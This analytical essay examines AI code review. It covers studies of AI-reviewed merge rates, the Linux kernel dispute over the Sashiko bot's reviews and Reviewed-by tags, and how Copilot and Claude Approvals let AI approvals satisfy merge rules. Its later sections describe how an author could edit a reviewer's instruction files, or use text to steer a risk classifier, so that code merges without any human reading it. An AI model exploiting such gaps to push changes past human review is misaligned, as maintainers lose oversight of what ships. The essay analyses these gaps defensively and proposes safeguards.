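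### Pull requests that only agents commented on

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, April 2026) reported that maintainers merged 45% of the pull requests reviewed only by AI agents, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Both groups are too narrow for this to be a comparison of AI and human reviewers on ordinary code.

The researchers used AIDev, a collection of pull requests written by coding agents. They started with 19,450 review comments (their abstract calls these pull requests) and ended up with 3,109 pull requests. They then excluded any with a formal approval, a request for changes or a dismissed review, which left 2,456 on which reviewers had only commented.

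Maintainers merged 127 of the 281 changes that only agents had commented on (45.2%) and 804 of the 1,176 that only people had commented on (68.4%). The remaining changes had comments from both, with merge rates between 61% and 68%. Some of the gap between the agent-only and people-only groups comes from changes that were still open, which made up 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. Without them, the merge rates are about 56% and 76%.

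A person must have been involved in many of the 127 merges, even though no person left a review comment. Some of the unmerged changes may well have had no human comments because nobody was interested in them, which would also explain why nobody merged them, whatever the agent had written.

The researchers also tried to measure how useful the agents' comments were. They searched for words about serious problems, such as crashes, failed builds and security flaws, and about architecture, performance and maintainability. After a manual check, they counted comments with these words as signal and the rest as noise. In 59 of the 98 agent-only pull requests that closed without a merge, at most 30% of the comments were signal.

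Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that noise contributed substantially to these changes being abandoned. Their evidence can't establish that, because they didn't measure the comments on the 127 changes that maintainers merged, which may have been just as noisy. The keyword method can also miss a useful comment that explains a mistake in plain language. The most common "review agent", which commented on 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general-purpose reviewer like Copilot.

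Noise was probably still a real problem. *CR-Bench*, which tested two AI models in two kinds of review agent, also found that agents can produce a lot of noise for each useful finding. But the April study is weak evidence about today's tools, because it analysed comments by models that newer ones have replaced.

### Copilot and maintainers' workload

Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied what happened after GitHub introduced Copilot as a reviewer in February 2025. Their data covers about 975,000 pull requests in 3,937 projects, mostly written in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. They compared 689 maintainers who started getting Copilot reviews with 1,902 who had none during the study.

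They measured merging speed with a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly something happens in two groups. A hazard ratio of 1.042 means that a pull request still open in one group is 4.2% more likely to be merged in the next short stretch of time than one still open in the other. If merge rates stayed constant over time, an average wait of ten days in the slower group would correspond to about 9.6 days in the faster one.

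The ratio was 1.042 for human-written changes that Copilot reviewed, so they merged slightly faster. For bot-written changes that Copilot reviewed, it was 0.785, which would stretch the ten days to nearly 13. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and they wrote about 1.7% of the pull requests. Most of the other bots followed fixed rules, as dependency updaters do.

Both ratios use the pull requests Copilot didn't review as the comparison group, whether people or bots wrote them. The 0.785 for bot-written changes that Copilot reviewed may therefore partly reflect how slowly these projects merge bots' changes in general, rather than any effect of Copilot's review.

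Faster merging of people's changes did not reduce maintainers' total work. After Copilot arrived, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. People sent many more changes in the first month, but the increase soon faded and the number eventually fell below the comparison group's. Bots' pull requests kept increasing. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot makes reviews more efficient but increases the overall burden because it encourages more contributions.

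This is plausible, since a contributor who expects feedback within minutes has less reason to hold back. But maintainers may also have adopted Copilot because they expected more work, and the study can't entirely rule that out. If the comment counts include Copilot's own comments, they also overstate how much extra discussion maintainers had to join.

### Which changes get an AI review

People choose which changes AI reviewers see and how deep the review is. GitHub encourages them to choose a deeper review for riskier code, so comparing Copilot's Lite and Balanced reviews in normal use would partly compare easy changes with hard ones. Requesting a review also shows that someone is interested in the change, so it is more likely to be merged even before Copilot comments.

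The Copilot study shows a sign of this. A second analysis adjusted for size but combined people's changes with bots'. In that analysis, Copilot-reviewed changes of average size merged at a rate about 16% higher than others, compared with the earlier figure of 4% for people's changes. Large changes merge more slowly, so the increase suggests that Copilot had tended to review larger ones.

The result for bots has a similar problem. Copilot could not carry out automatically requested reviews of bot-written pull requests until August 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), and the study's data ended in February. So someone probably had to request many of these reviews manually. Maintainers might request a review when an update looks risky and merge routine version changes right away. The reviewed changes would then take longer even if Copilot's comments were excellent.

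### What merge rates and speed leave out

Merge rate and merge speed don't show whether the merged code works or whether someone has to repair it a month later. A good reviewer sometimes lowers the merge rate by stopping bad changes, and a careless reviewer can make merging very fast by finding no problems.

Counting accepted comments comes closer to measuring what maintainers care about, but a contributor may accept a pointless suggestion just to get the pull request through. DoorDash, a delivery company that built its own AI reviewer, warns that acceptance rates, thumbs-up ratings and single overall scores can make a reviewer look useful even when it isn't. DoorDash instead replays old pull requests and checks whether the reviewer raises real problems that a person could act on.

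Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, measured how often AI-written changes got an independent human review. The rate was higher or lower than for human-written changes depending on whether they counted the developer who had started the agent as a reviewer of its work or as its author, and either choice is reasonable.

A stronger test of an AI reviewer would randomly assign its reviews among similar pull requests, then count the bugs users later ran into and the hours maintainers spent. None of the studies above did that. So far, there is decent evidence that current AI reviewers find real bugs, but much less evidence that projects using them end up with better code.

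### Correct changes that nobody wants

Agarwal and colleagues note that, besides finding defects, reviews spread knowledge, bring in newcomers and keep a team aware of what is changing. A maintainer also has to decide whether the project should have the change at all, which an AI reviewer can't tell from whether the code runs.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that many AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, would not be merged into the projects they were written for. METR thought that better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards, and the models have improved since March. Even with those problems fixed, projects may still get changes they don't want. AutoGPT, for example, now gets pull requests that work but don't fit its plans.

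AI reviewers can help check whether code does what a project wants if the project has written that down. GitHub says Copilot can catch code that looks reasonable in isolation but doesn't match the project's requirements. At tldraw, though, the written issues were part of the problem, because the founder had used AI to expand them from rough notes. An AI reviewer that compared an outsider's code with one of those issues might have found nothing wrong.

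An AI reviewer can improve the parts of a change while making the whole less acceptable to a maintainer. Xu and colleagues describe a pull request that kept growing during a long exchange between its author and Copilot. The maintainer eventually wrote that the pull request "seems to attempt to do everything at once" and asked the author to split it up and think about what it was supposed to achieve.

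## Can a machine vouch for a change? The Linux kernel's dispute

A maintainer can use an AI reviewer's comments without trusting it, because someone who knows the code can check whether a reported bug is real. A report that a change is fine is much harder to check. In March 2026, Linux kernel developers disagreed about whether patch authors had to answer an AI reviewer's comments. In May they argued about whether the same system could issue Reviewed-by tags, which reviewers use to vouch for a patch.

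### How Sashiko reviews a patch

The AI reviewer, Sashiko, is named after a Japanese style of stitching that reinforces worn cloth. Roman Gushchin, a kernel developer at Google, announced it on 17 March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026). Sashiko reviews every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list and several others. Google pays for the computing, and the public service initially used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. The Linux Foundation owns the code, which is open source and can also work with other companies' models.

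Sashiko first has to apply a patch to a copy of the kernel's code. The model then reviews the patch in several stages, following instructions that the developer Chris Mason originally wrote, some of them specific to one part of the kernel. Sashiko's own description compares the system to a team of specialists who examine areas such as overall design, security, resource handling, and concurrency (what happens when several pieces of code run at once). The model also reads the code around the change. An average review uses about 3.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Gushchin tried running an open model on his laptop and found it orders of magnitude too slow.

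The kernel developers therefore depend on Google's generosity. In *Development tools*, an LWN article, Corbet (2026) expects it to end at some point. He recalls that Google once gave developers free phones and now expects them to buy their own. He hopes kernel developers will still be able to do their own reviews when Google's generosity ends.

### The bugs that reviewers missed

Gushchin's main figure is that Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs, which he chose using "Fixes" tags. A developer who fixes a bug adds this tag to identify the earlier change that caused it, so a tester can check whether Sashiko would have caught the bug in that change.

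All 1,000 bugs had got into the kernel, so human reviewers had missed every one. The test measures how much Sashiko could add to the existing process, and finding 53% of those bugs is a lot to add. It doesn't show that Sashiko reviews code better than people do, because the sample leaves out every bug that people caught in time. Sashiko might have missed many of those.

The figure also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer that objected to every line would have found all 1,000 bugs. Gushchin acknowledged that false alarms were much harder to measure. After checking some reviews by hand, he thought Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised too many trivial points, and he asked for better benchmarks.

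He had seen fast progress, from a little over 30% a couple of months earlier, thanks to better models and instructions. He didn't expect 100%, because some build failures and performance problems are nearly impossible to spot by reading the code.

### Must authors answer the AI?

Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintains parts of the kernel's memory-management code, welcomed Sashiko the next day. In his reply to the announcement, *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026), he called it very useful as an extra tool and said he planned to fix bugs it had found in his own patches. But he found it much noisier than Claude running Mason's instructions, and he didn't want it emailing reviews yet.

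On 19 March Stoakes posted a new version of nine patches that tidied up a function for handling huge pages (large blocks of memory). The discussion under *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory* (2026) soon turned to Sashiko. Andrew Morton, who maintains the whole memory-management subsystem, complained that Sashiko kept listing possible problems half a day after he had merged patches. He suggested waiting a day so that authors could read the AI review and perhaps send a new version.

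Two days later Morton said he would not take patches that Sashiko had failed to apply, and would not take the others "unless all Sashiko questions are resolved or convincingly refuted." This made answering Sashiko a condition of merging, though no software enforced it. An author could still reject a comment if Morton found the reasons convincing.

Stoakes replied, "Andrew, for crying out loud. Please don't do this." He had just worked a 13-hour day revising three sets of patches. Two of them didn't apply in Sashiko, though they did apply to the memory-management code. Gushchin explained that Sashiko couldn't yet handle a new version of patches when Morton had already taken the old one. So some authors would have been waiting because of a limitation in the tool that they couldn't fix.

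Stoakes had other objections. A newcomer might revise a patch again and again to satisfy comments that Sashiko had made up, until a maintainer told them to stop. Sashiko might contradict a human maintainer. It could also raise new points each time it ran, so an author might never finish answering them. Some of its comments were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered, which made more work for people already short of time.

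Pedro Falcato, another developer, objected that Morton had never required a review from the human experts responsible for the code but now wanted one from an AI system. David Hildenbrand, who often reviews code for the subsystem, also found it a pain to dig through the AI's output, though he occasionally found something useful in it.

Morton answered that the first rule was not to add bugs. He said that Sashiko found bugs, and that even a 50% hit rate would justify the time people spent checking. He thought it would be a good trade if the subsystem merged less code with fewer bugs.

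### Two ways to count

Morton then counted the replies to his own emails about Sashiko's reviews and found what he called "a really high hit rate". In 22 cases the author agreed that the patches needed changes, and in two the author said they didn't. One reply was unclear, a few said that other code needed changing, and 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet.

Stoakes counted ten of the unanswered emails and got 22 out of 35, or about 63%. More importantly, he pointed out that Morton was counting reviews with at least one correct comment. He estimated that about half of the individual comments had some validity.

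Both men could be right. If each comment independently has a 50% chance of being correct, a review with two comments has a 75% chance of containing at least one correct comment. The chance rises to 88% with three comments and 94% with four. Morton could therefore see useful results from nearly every review while authors found that half the comments were wrong.

Morton's figure is a good argument for reading Sashiko's reviews but a much weaker one for making people answer every comment, since that burden depends on how many comments are wrong. Authors also had a reason to agree with an email from the person who decides whether to merge their work.

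Gushchin, who also helps maintain memory management, didn't support Morton's condition either. He thought it reasonable to require answers about critical and high-severity problems, but not about everything an AI model reported, especially as its output varies between runs. Stoakes similarly wanted the maintainers of each part of the subsystem to decide which serious findings deserved attention, with no duty to answer the rest and no rule about whether Sashiko could apply a patch. He also suggested a tick or cross beside each comment, so that people could record whether it was right without writing an explanation.

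### How much had people reviewed?

Falcato's complaint led to a second argument, about how many patches got into the kernel without a proper human review. Morton said very few did. Mike Rapoport, another memory-management developer, counted the patches that had no Reviewed-by or Acked-by tag. In kernel version 6.15, these made up 115 of the subsystem's 289 patches (40%). The share fell to 14% in the next version and has been between 9% and 13% since. Rapoport attributed the drop to the decision to put named people in charge of different parts of the code.

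Stoakes used a stricter test, which required one of those people to have written or signed off on the patch. From version 6.15 on, 229 of 1,358 patches (17%) failed it. Both counts leave out DAMON, a memory-monitoring system whose maintainer often works without another reviewer. Morton had already told Falcato that he took patches early to give them weeks of extra testing, and that he chased missing reviews before moving anything into his stable branch.

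These numbers also affect how impressive the 53% is, because some of the bugs that "human reviewers" missed may have been in patches that no other person had read closely. Finding those bugs would still count in Sashiko's favor, but a human reviewer might also have found them if given an hour.

Rapoport argued that if it was worth slowing down for an AI review, it was also worth slowing down for a human one. He added that AI models could find possible bugs but couldn't recognise code that would be hard to maintain.

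### Other people's bugs

Sashiko can also annoy a patch's author by reporting real problems in code that the patch didn't introduce. Brian Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, studied this in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026). He collected Sashiko's results for 406 sets of memory-management patches and extracted 466 findings from the 204 reviews whose full text he could get. He then sorted the findings with a program that searched for phrases such as "not introduced by this patch".

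About 72% of the findings concerned the patch itself, 12% concerned how it interacted with existing code, and 9% concerned bugs that were already there. The program couldn't classify the rest. Findings about existing bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average and more than three quarters in a few cases.

Exelbierd found almost no evidence for another of his suspicions, that Sashiko kept reporting the same old bugs to different authors. In a sample from the main kernel list, only one pair of findings was similar enough to count as a repeat, and both came from similar patches by the same author.

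The 9% is probably too low. A reader commenting on LWN's *Exelbierd* (2026) pointed out that the method identifies a bug as old only if Sashiko labels it as old, and linked to a review containing only old problems that the method would have missed. Exelbierd agreed about that example. He also didn't measure how many findings were correct, which was Morton and Stoakes's main disagreement.

The kernel developer Paul McKenney wrote that an old bug still needs fixing, but perhaps not by the person who sent the patch, especially if that person is a newcomer. Under Morton's condition, the patch's author would at least have had to deal with the review comment.

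Morton and Stoakes didn't reach agreement. Morton said that he, like everyone else, was still working out how to use the tool. On 21 April he announced that he intended to begin stepping away from memory management, which he had maintained since before it was a separate subsystem. According to LWN's *A new era for memory-management maintainership*, developers at that year's Linux storage, filesystem, memory-management and BPF summit used one of their first sessions to discuss how to run the subsystem after him, but left many questions open.

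### The bot signs a patch

By May, Sashiko could email its reviews to maintainers in the parts of the kernel where they were wanted. When it found nothing wrong, maintainers still had to check its website to learn that it had finished. Gushchin tried to spare them this step by having the bot reply with a Reviewed-by tag.

Krzysztof Kozlowski, who helps maintain the files that describe hardware to the kernel, saw one of these tags and objected on 16 May in *Stop false review statements* (2026). "You are a bot, a tool," he wrote. "Stop faking tags." He promised to oppose every such tag.

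He based his argument on the kernel's documentation. A reviewer who offers the tag makes a declaration that begins "By offering my Reviewed-by: tag, I state that", and a tool can't state anything in the first person. The documentation defines the tag as a statement of opinion that the patch is appropriate and has no serious problems left, and a tool has no opinions. Finally, any interested reviewer who has done the work can offer the tag, and in English a reviewer is a person. He later gave a dog and a hammer as examples of things that aren't reviewers.

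Guenter Roeck, who maintains the hardware monitoring code, had agreed to receive the bot's emails. He asked which rule barred an AI from giving the tag. The kernel had a policy on contributions made with AI, but he knew of none on reviews. Until somebody wrote one, he would treat Kozlowski's view as an opinion and ignore his objections in the code he maintained.

Roeck also defended the reviews. Sashiko had found many real bugs for him, including some in patches that already carried Reviewed-by tags from people. After several weeks he trusted its feedback "significantly more than human reviews".

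Corbet, who had written the rule, said that nobody was thinking about automated reviewers at the time, so the text didn't address them. But he said that he and everyone who agreed to it had human reviewers in mind, and that extending it to bots seemed "a stretch". His account supports Kozlowski on what the rule was intended to mean and Roeck on the point that there was no explicit ban.

### A finding or a commitment?

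Roeck's evidence mostly concerned Sashiko's ability to find bugs, and his opponents could accept it while still rejecting the tag. Gushchin pointed out that automated tools had used the Reported-by tag for years. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, replied that Reported-by shows that a tool found a problem. Other developers can judge that problem for themselves, but with a Reviewed-by tag they have to rely on the reviewer.

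Gushchin's own test shows how far they could rely on Sashiko. Suppose 10 patches in 100 contain a bug that people will miss. If Sashiko catches 53% of such bugs, it will flag about five of those patches and pass the other five. A clean review then lowers the chance of a hidden bug from 10% to about 5%. That's useful, but it doesn't justify stating that no serious problems remain. A tag from a tired human reviewer may not justify it either, which was part of Roeck's point.

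Jani Nikula, who works on graphics drivers at Intel, thought that Sashiko's reviews often contained good questions. He still found its approval harder to use than its criticism, because a maintainer can't tell from a bare approval how thorough the review was. Human reviewers build up a record over time, but "Sashiko" is a name for whatever model and computing budget its operators are using, so a change of model could make its earlier record misleading.

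Konstantin Ryabitsev (2026), who develops b4, a tool maintainers use to collect patches and tags, saw responsibility as the main problem. He described adding oneself to a patch as "a *binding responsibility* for the change." Kernel tools copy the people named in Reviewed-by lines on later messages about the code. If the bot is named, the message goes to an address where no developer will read it. Better reviews wouldn't solve this, but an operator who agreed to answer those messages might.

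Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, was thinking about future reviewers. Maintainers already give some people's tags great weight and ignore others, so in that respect an AI reviewer is nothing new. But when a junior reviewer approves a patch and misses a problem, other developers can explain what went wrong and the reviewer improves, so Pinchart was happy to put up with some poor reviews. A bot produces far more poor reviews and doesn't learn from the conversation.

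Gushchin can improve Sashiko's instructions when people report mistakes, and Google can supply a better model, as Pinchart partly acknowledged. Sashiko may well improve faster than most junior reviewers. But a better tool wouldn't give the kernel another person who could one day take charge of some code.

Graphics developers have a more immediate reason to keep the tag for people. In parts of their subsystem, at least two people must be involved in a patch before anyone can add it, and a Reviewed-by tag is one way to show this. Nikula (2026) expected that requirement to remain even if kernel developers found a way to record AI reviews. If Sashiko's tag counted, one person working with the bot could appear to meet the requirement. Sashiko's tags would also have distorted Rapoport's figures, because the share of unreviewed patches would have fallen without anyone reading more code.

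### What the AI rules cover

The policy Roeck mentioned deals with AI that helps write patches. According to Corbet (2025), kernel developers had been debating such patches since mid-2025, when the developer Sasha Levin gave a talk about using an AI model to write one. The resulting document on coding assistants asks contributors to add an Assisted-by line listing the AI tool, the model version, and any other analysis tools they used.

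An Assisted-by tag shows maintainers how an author produced a patch, for which the author is still responsible, while a Reviewed-by tag adds another person's judgment. Theodore Ts'o, who maintains the ext4 filesystem, noted in the May discussion that the Assisted-by format names the model for a good reason, since the tool's name alone is of little use to a maintainer. But the document was about writing code, so it didn't settle what an AI reviewer could sign.

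In January, developers had also discussed broader guidelines for tool-generated content. Dan Williams of Intel argued that the kernel community accepts contributions largely because it trusts their authors, and that AI tools let people submit code they couldn't debug. He suggested that contributors should generally be able to show they could review a patch as complex as their own before expecting the community's full attention.

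Levin (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] [v5] Documentation* replied that 1,902 people, about a third of all contributors, contributed exactly one change each between versions 6.12 and 6.18. Only 177 of them were credited in a Reviewed-by tag. He concluded that Williams's rule would have kept out more than 1,700 people. That goes a little too far, because someone may be able to review a patch without having done so publicly. But the figures show how few newcomers could prove that ability with the kernel's records.

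A developer's good record doesn't guarantee acceptance either. LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* describes two large AI-assisted contributions from established, respected developers, which their colleagues received quite differently.

Using AI to review code raises fewer legal worries than using it to write. *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (Mason, 2026) quotes a message in which Ts'o argued that developers could safely ignore copyright when they asked an AI model to review code, but not when they pasted the model's text into the kernel's documentation.

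### Why the estimates disagree

Maintainers disagreed enormously about how often Sashiko was right:

| Maintainer | Code | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski, May | Hardware descriptions | 80–90% false |
| Roeck, May | Hardware monitoring | 80–90% true |
| Stoakes, March | Memory management | About half of individual comments valid |

All three gave rough impressions, and they may have counted different things. Roeck might count a report of an old bug as true, while someone who only wanted comments on the patch might count it as noise. Ts'o's ext4 developers also complained about reports of old bugs, and of real but harmless flaws, such as one in code that only guesses which data a program will read next. They thought Sashiko was better at finding problems than at suggesting solutions, but they still found its reviews good enough to send to their whole mailing list.

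The code being reviewed probably matters too. Gushchin said in March that some subsystems had good instructions for Sashiko and others didn't. Danilo Krummrich, who works on both C and Rust code in the kernel, found its feedback decent for C but weaker for Rust. It sometimes got the meaning of the code wrong where the two languages met. Rust also prevents most of the memory errors that he thought the model was especially good at finding, so even a reviewer equally good at both languages would have fewer real bugs to report in Rust code.

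Something similar could explain part of the gap between Roeck and Kozlowski. A hardware-monitoring driver is ordinary C code, and failing to release memory in C is a bug under almost any conventions. Whether a hardware description is acceptable depends more on rules and habits that Sashiko may not know. Gushchin himself had concluded in March that a good review needs social context that is hard to get from code, because a practice accepted in one subsystem may be considered bad in another.

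Kozlowski had also stopped reading the reviews, so any later improvement wouldn't have changed his mind. Stoakes's ticks and crosses could have replaced three people's impressions with a count for each subsystem.

### Plain words instead of a tag

Gushchin paused the tags within hours while people discussed what to use instead. He wasn't attached to Reviewed-by and had chosen it as the most obvious way to report a clean review. He accepted Kroah-Hartman's suggestion of an ordinary sentence saying that the tool had found no problems, with a link, in a form that the kernel's software wouldn't pick up as a tag.

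This fixed the practical problem but left the rule's wording unchanged, though Roeck had wanted the rule spelled out. Arnaldo Carvalho de Melo, who contributes to Sashiko, suggested a new tag, "AI-analysed-by", and Corbet suggested "Scanned-by". Ts'o observed that "Scanned-by" wouldn't show what the scan had found, and preferred a link to the review.

Kozlowski saw no reason to record the scan. The kernel's history doesn't list every older checking tool that passed a patch, and he didn't expect to care a year later that an AI model had looked at it. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another maintainer, wanted authors to mention Sashiko when it had led them to change something, and to say what they had changed. That seems the most useful record, because a later reader can check the stated change against the code. Some authors were already mentioning Sashiko. Two months after the announcement, Chehab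 found its name in 138 lines of the kernel's history.

The developers left the larger choice to each subsystem. Kroah-Hartman was willing to use Google's free computing for maintainers who wanted the reviews, and stressed that nobody was forcing the others. Ts'o compared this to Intel's automated testing service, saying developers had long accepted its reports, despite its closed code, because they were useful and had few false alarms. Pinchart thought the comparison was backwards because Intel's closed system ran open tools, while Sashiko is an open system that runs a closed model.

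Letting each subsystem choose its own email settings works less well when a patch touches several subsystems. In those cases Sashiko combined their settings, so people could receive reviews that their own subsystem hadn't asked for. Kozlowski had been getting some because a colleague had put his address on the list, and Gushchin removed the address. Other people had complained to Roeck that they weren't getting the reviews.

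Krummrich worried that if a review went only to the author, the author might rewrite the patch to address Sashiko's objection before any maintainer had seen it. He asked for the bot to tell authors to raise its findings with everyone else first. Gushchin was willing to add this, but thought it would be simpler to copy in the mailing list, where a second person could check the AI's findings.

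## How does an AI's approval come to count toward a merge?

Kernel maintainers decide how much weight to give a Reviewed-by tag, so it made sense for them to argue about what a bot's tag would mean. GitHub counts approvals automatically. If a branch requires one approval and a pull request gets it from an account whose reviews count, the pull request meets that requirement, whatever the maintainers think the approval means.

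GitHub dealt with an early version of this problem in January 2022. Automated jobs on its GitHub Actions service could approve pull requests, so a developer could use one to supply the required approval and then merge a change that was, in GitHub's words, "not reviewed by another user". GitHub added a setting that lets an organisation stop these approvals from counting. It let them count by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so an administrator had to turn them off.

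GitHub's stated reason assumes that an approval is evidence that a second person looked at the code. A job that approves everything can't replace that person. An AI reviewer is a harder case because it does examine the code and often finds real bugs.

### Copilot's approvals

In July 2026, GitHub still described Copilot as always leaving a "Comment" review, which couldn't satisfy a required approval. That changed on 1 September. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment appears in the overview comment and doesn't count toward a merge, but administrators can also let Copilot submit an approval that satisfies the requirement "the same way a teammate's approval would", according to GitHub's documentation.

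Real approvals are off by default, and administrators control them at three levels. An enterprise, an account that can contain several organisations, can keep them off everywhere or let each organisation decide. An organisation can turn them on for all, some or none of its repositories, or leave the choice to each repository's administrators. Repository administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths, such as the documentation folder. The feature is also available on individual Copilot plans, so volunteers who maintain a project alone can use it.

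If someone pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, and the author has to request another review. The announcement compares this with a human reviewer's approval, though GitHub dismisses a human's approval only if the project has turned on the setting for it.

Approvals were still in public preview in late September. In November, GitHub gave users a way to report an assessment they disagree with. It also added fields that let other software identify Copilot's reviews. A project could use these fields to check whether a person had approved a change.

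When Copilot reviews a pull request, it reads the project's instructions for AI tools from the branch under review, not from the main version of the code. GitHub explains that this lets people test changes to the instructions before merging them. This matters more now that Copilot can approve pull requests. If its approval counts toward a merge, an author can edit the instructions Copilot follows in the same pull request that needs approving. Leaving the instruction files out of the paths Copilot may approve would be a sensible precaution.

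### Anthropic's policy file

Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of three agents for GitHub pull requests, on 23 November. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes what each agent does. Code Review looks for problems. PR Steward fixes failing tests and responds to reviewers' comments, but doesn't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals works out who still has to approve a change and can sometimes approve it itself.

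A team using Claude Approvals writes its rules in a file in the repository. Each rule specifies the files it covers, how many people must approve, and whether Claude may approve. A rule can also have conditions based on facts, such as how many lines changed or who opened the pull request, or on a classifier, an AI model that answers a question such as how risky the change is. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* gives the example of requiring two people for billing code but only one for test fixtures (sample data that tests use) once Code Review has passed.

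When a pull request arrives, the software reads the rules from the project's default branch, so an author can't loosen them in the pull request they are trying to merge. It follows the strictest rule that applies, then counts the approvals and shows what is missing, for example "Waiting on human review from any person (1/2)". If the rules allow it, Claude posts an approving review.

Mawer (2026) argues in *Claude Approvals* that the most useful part is having to write down which people need to approve which changes. Mawer thinks most teams have never done this and rely on a GitHub setting that requires one approval. That's probably right, though Kubernetes has long had files that list who can approve each part of its code.

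Anthropic recommends that most teams start in observe mode. In this mode, according to *Claude Ship*, Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing, so a team can compare them with its own reviewers' decisions.

*Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* (ryanvale, 2026) points out that observe mode can still change how a project works. If the policy covers every file in a pull request, automatic Code Reviews normally stop unless a matching rule specifically mentions them. The approvals check also usually ends with a "neutral" result, which GitHub treats as a pass. A team that adds a policy just to try it out could therefore get fewer AI reviews than before, while the check appears to have passed.

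### Merging without a second reader

Anthropic's documentation describes how a change can merge when nobody except its author has looked at it. The approvals check blocks a merge only if the project has made it a required check on GitHub, and it normally doesn't block anything in observe mode. The policy may also require no one else's approval. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can meet that requirement.

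In the last case on Anthropic's page, allowing Claude to approve a change doesn't start a Code Review, so Claude can approve something that neither a person nor an AI has reviewed. This is close to the problem GitHub tried to fix in 2022. A team can avoid it by letting Claude approve only after Code Review passes.

GitHub and Anthropic also use different numbers for roughly the same requirement. On GitHub, requiring one approval has traditionally meant that two people were involved, because authors can't approve their own pull requests. Anthropic counts "seats", and an author with write access fills one without approving anything. The author alone can therefore satisfy a one-seat policy, and two seats are roughly equivalent to GitHub's one approval. A team that copies the number 1 from its GitHub settings into its policy will no longer require a second reader.

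Mawer's main complaint is that the first starter policy in Anthropic's setup guide requires only one approval and lets Claude give it when Code Review passes. Mawer tried the policy on a real repository and found that almost every change to a dependency, an automated job or the instructions for AI agents could merge without anyone but the author looking at it.

Claude Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to some files, including the policy itself and the list of code owners. But that requirement doesn't cover the main instruction files for agents or the folder that holds GitHub's automated jobs. I'd have expected it to cover both, because they control what software does in the project when no maintainer is watching.

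Mawer quotes Anthropic's warning that an author's text "can steer a classifier's answer" and so reduce the number of reviewers a change needs. Mawer proposes that a classifier should be able to add reviewers but never remove them. Wrongly labeling a change risky leads to an unnecessary review, but wrongly labeling it routine keeps it from the person who might have caught the mistake.

This rule seems right to me, although it gives up some of the time teams hope to save. They could still let small documentation fixes through with a rule based on file paths and line counts. Such a rule is cruder than an AI model's judgment, but anyone can read it and know what it lets through.

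### One agent-written change

Suppose Ana and Ben maintain a small library whose main branch requires one approval. Ana asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent works through her account, so GitHub records her as the author.

Under the ordinary rules, Ana can't approve the pull request, so Ben has to. If he is away, the change waits. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* confirms that administrators can merge without an approval. Ana is an administrator and could do this, but she would at least know she was bypassing the rule.

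Now suppose they turn on Copilot's approvals. Ana requests a review, and Copilot finds nothing wrong and approves. The pull request now has the one approval it needs, so Ana can merge it. If she chose automatic merging when she opened it, GitHub merges it as soon as Copilot approves and the tests pass. Ben may never hear about the change, and no rule requires Ana to read what her agent wrote.

GitHub already guards against a similar situation by preventing someone who assigns an issue to Copilot from approving the resulting pull request. This rule sensibly treats the person directing an agent as an author of its work, since otherwise one person could both request a change and approve it. But the rule doesn't stop Ana if an AI reviewer can approve the change for her.

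With Claude Approvals, the result depends on how many seats the policy requires. If it requires one and lets Claude approve, Ana fills the seat as the author, Claude's review supplies the approval that GitHub requires, and Ben isn't needed. If it requires two, Ben is needed as well. If it requires none and the agent has its own bot account, the change can merge without Ana or Ben looking at it.

A stranger who opens a pull request has no write access, so they don't count as one of the people required for a merge, and they can't merge the change themselves. Someone in the project has to merge it or turn on automatic merging, but with Copilot's approval, that person can do so without reading the code.

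| What satisfies the rule | Who has read the code |
|---|---|
| A maintainer approves | The maintainer, and the author if they checked the agent's work |
| Copilot's approval counts | Copilot, and possibly no person |
| Claude policy requires one person, and the author has write access | Possibly only the author |
| Claude policy requires one person, and the author is an outsider | Someone other than the author |
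| Claude policy requires nobody, and a bot is the author | Possibly no person, and an AI only if the policy also requires a review |

The first row holds only if the maintainer did the review properly. Required approvals have never prevented people from approving code they haven't read. But Ben would be breaking an expectation if he did that, whereas people in Ana's project no longer expect a second person to read the code.

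Ana and Ben could use AI approvals and still require a person's approval. Since November 2025, GitHub has let projects require approvals from a particular team for particular files, according to GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025). If the team contains only people, Copilot's approval can't replace theirs. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, recommends this kind of rule, under which agents may propose and review code but a human must explicitly approve it before it merges.

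### Maintainers with their own agents

Some projects have responded to the surge of outside contributions by running their own agents. The AI SDK, a toolkit from the company Vercel for building AI into software, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests by late June 2026. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Vercel set up a group of agents to handle them. One reproduces a reported bug, another fixes it, and a third reviews the fix. Four weeks later, Vercel said its agents were writing 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70–80% of issues.

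These are big numbers for four weeks, and it's hard to see how volunteers could have done as much. But a closed issue isn't necessarily fixed, since an agent might close a report because it's a duplicate or because nobody could reproduce the bug. The figures also don't show how much time Vercel's engineers spent checking the agents' work.

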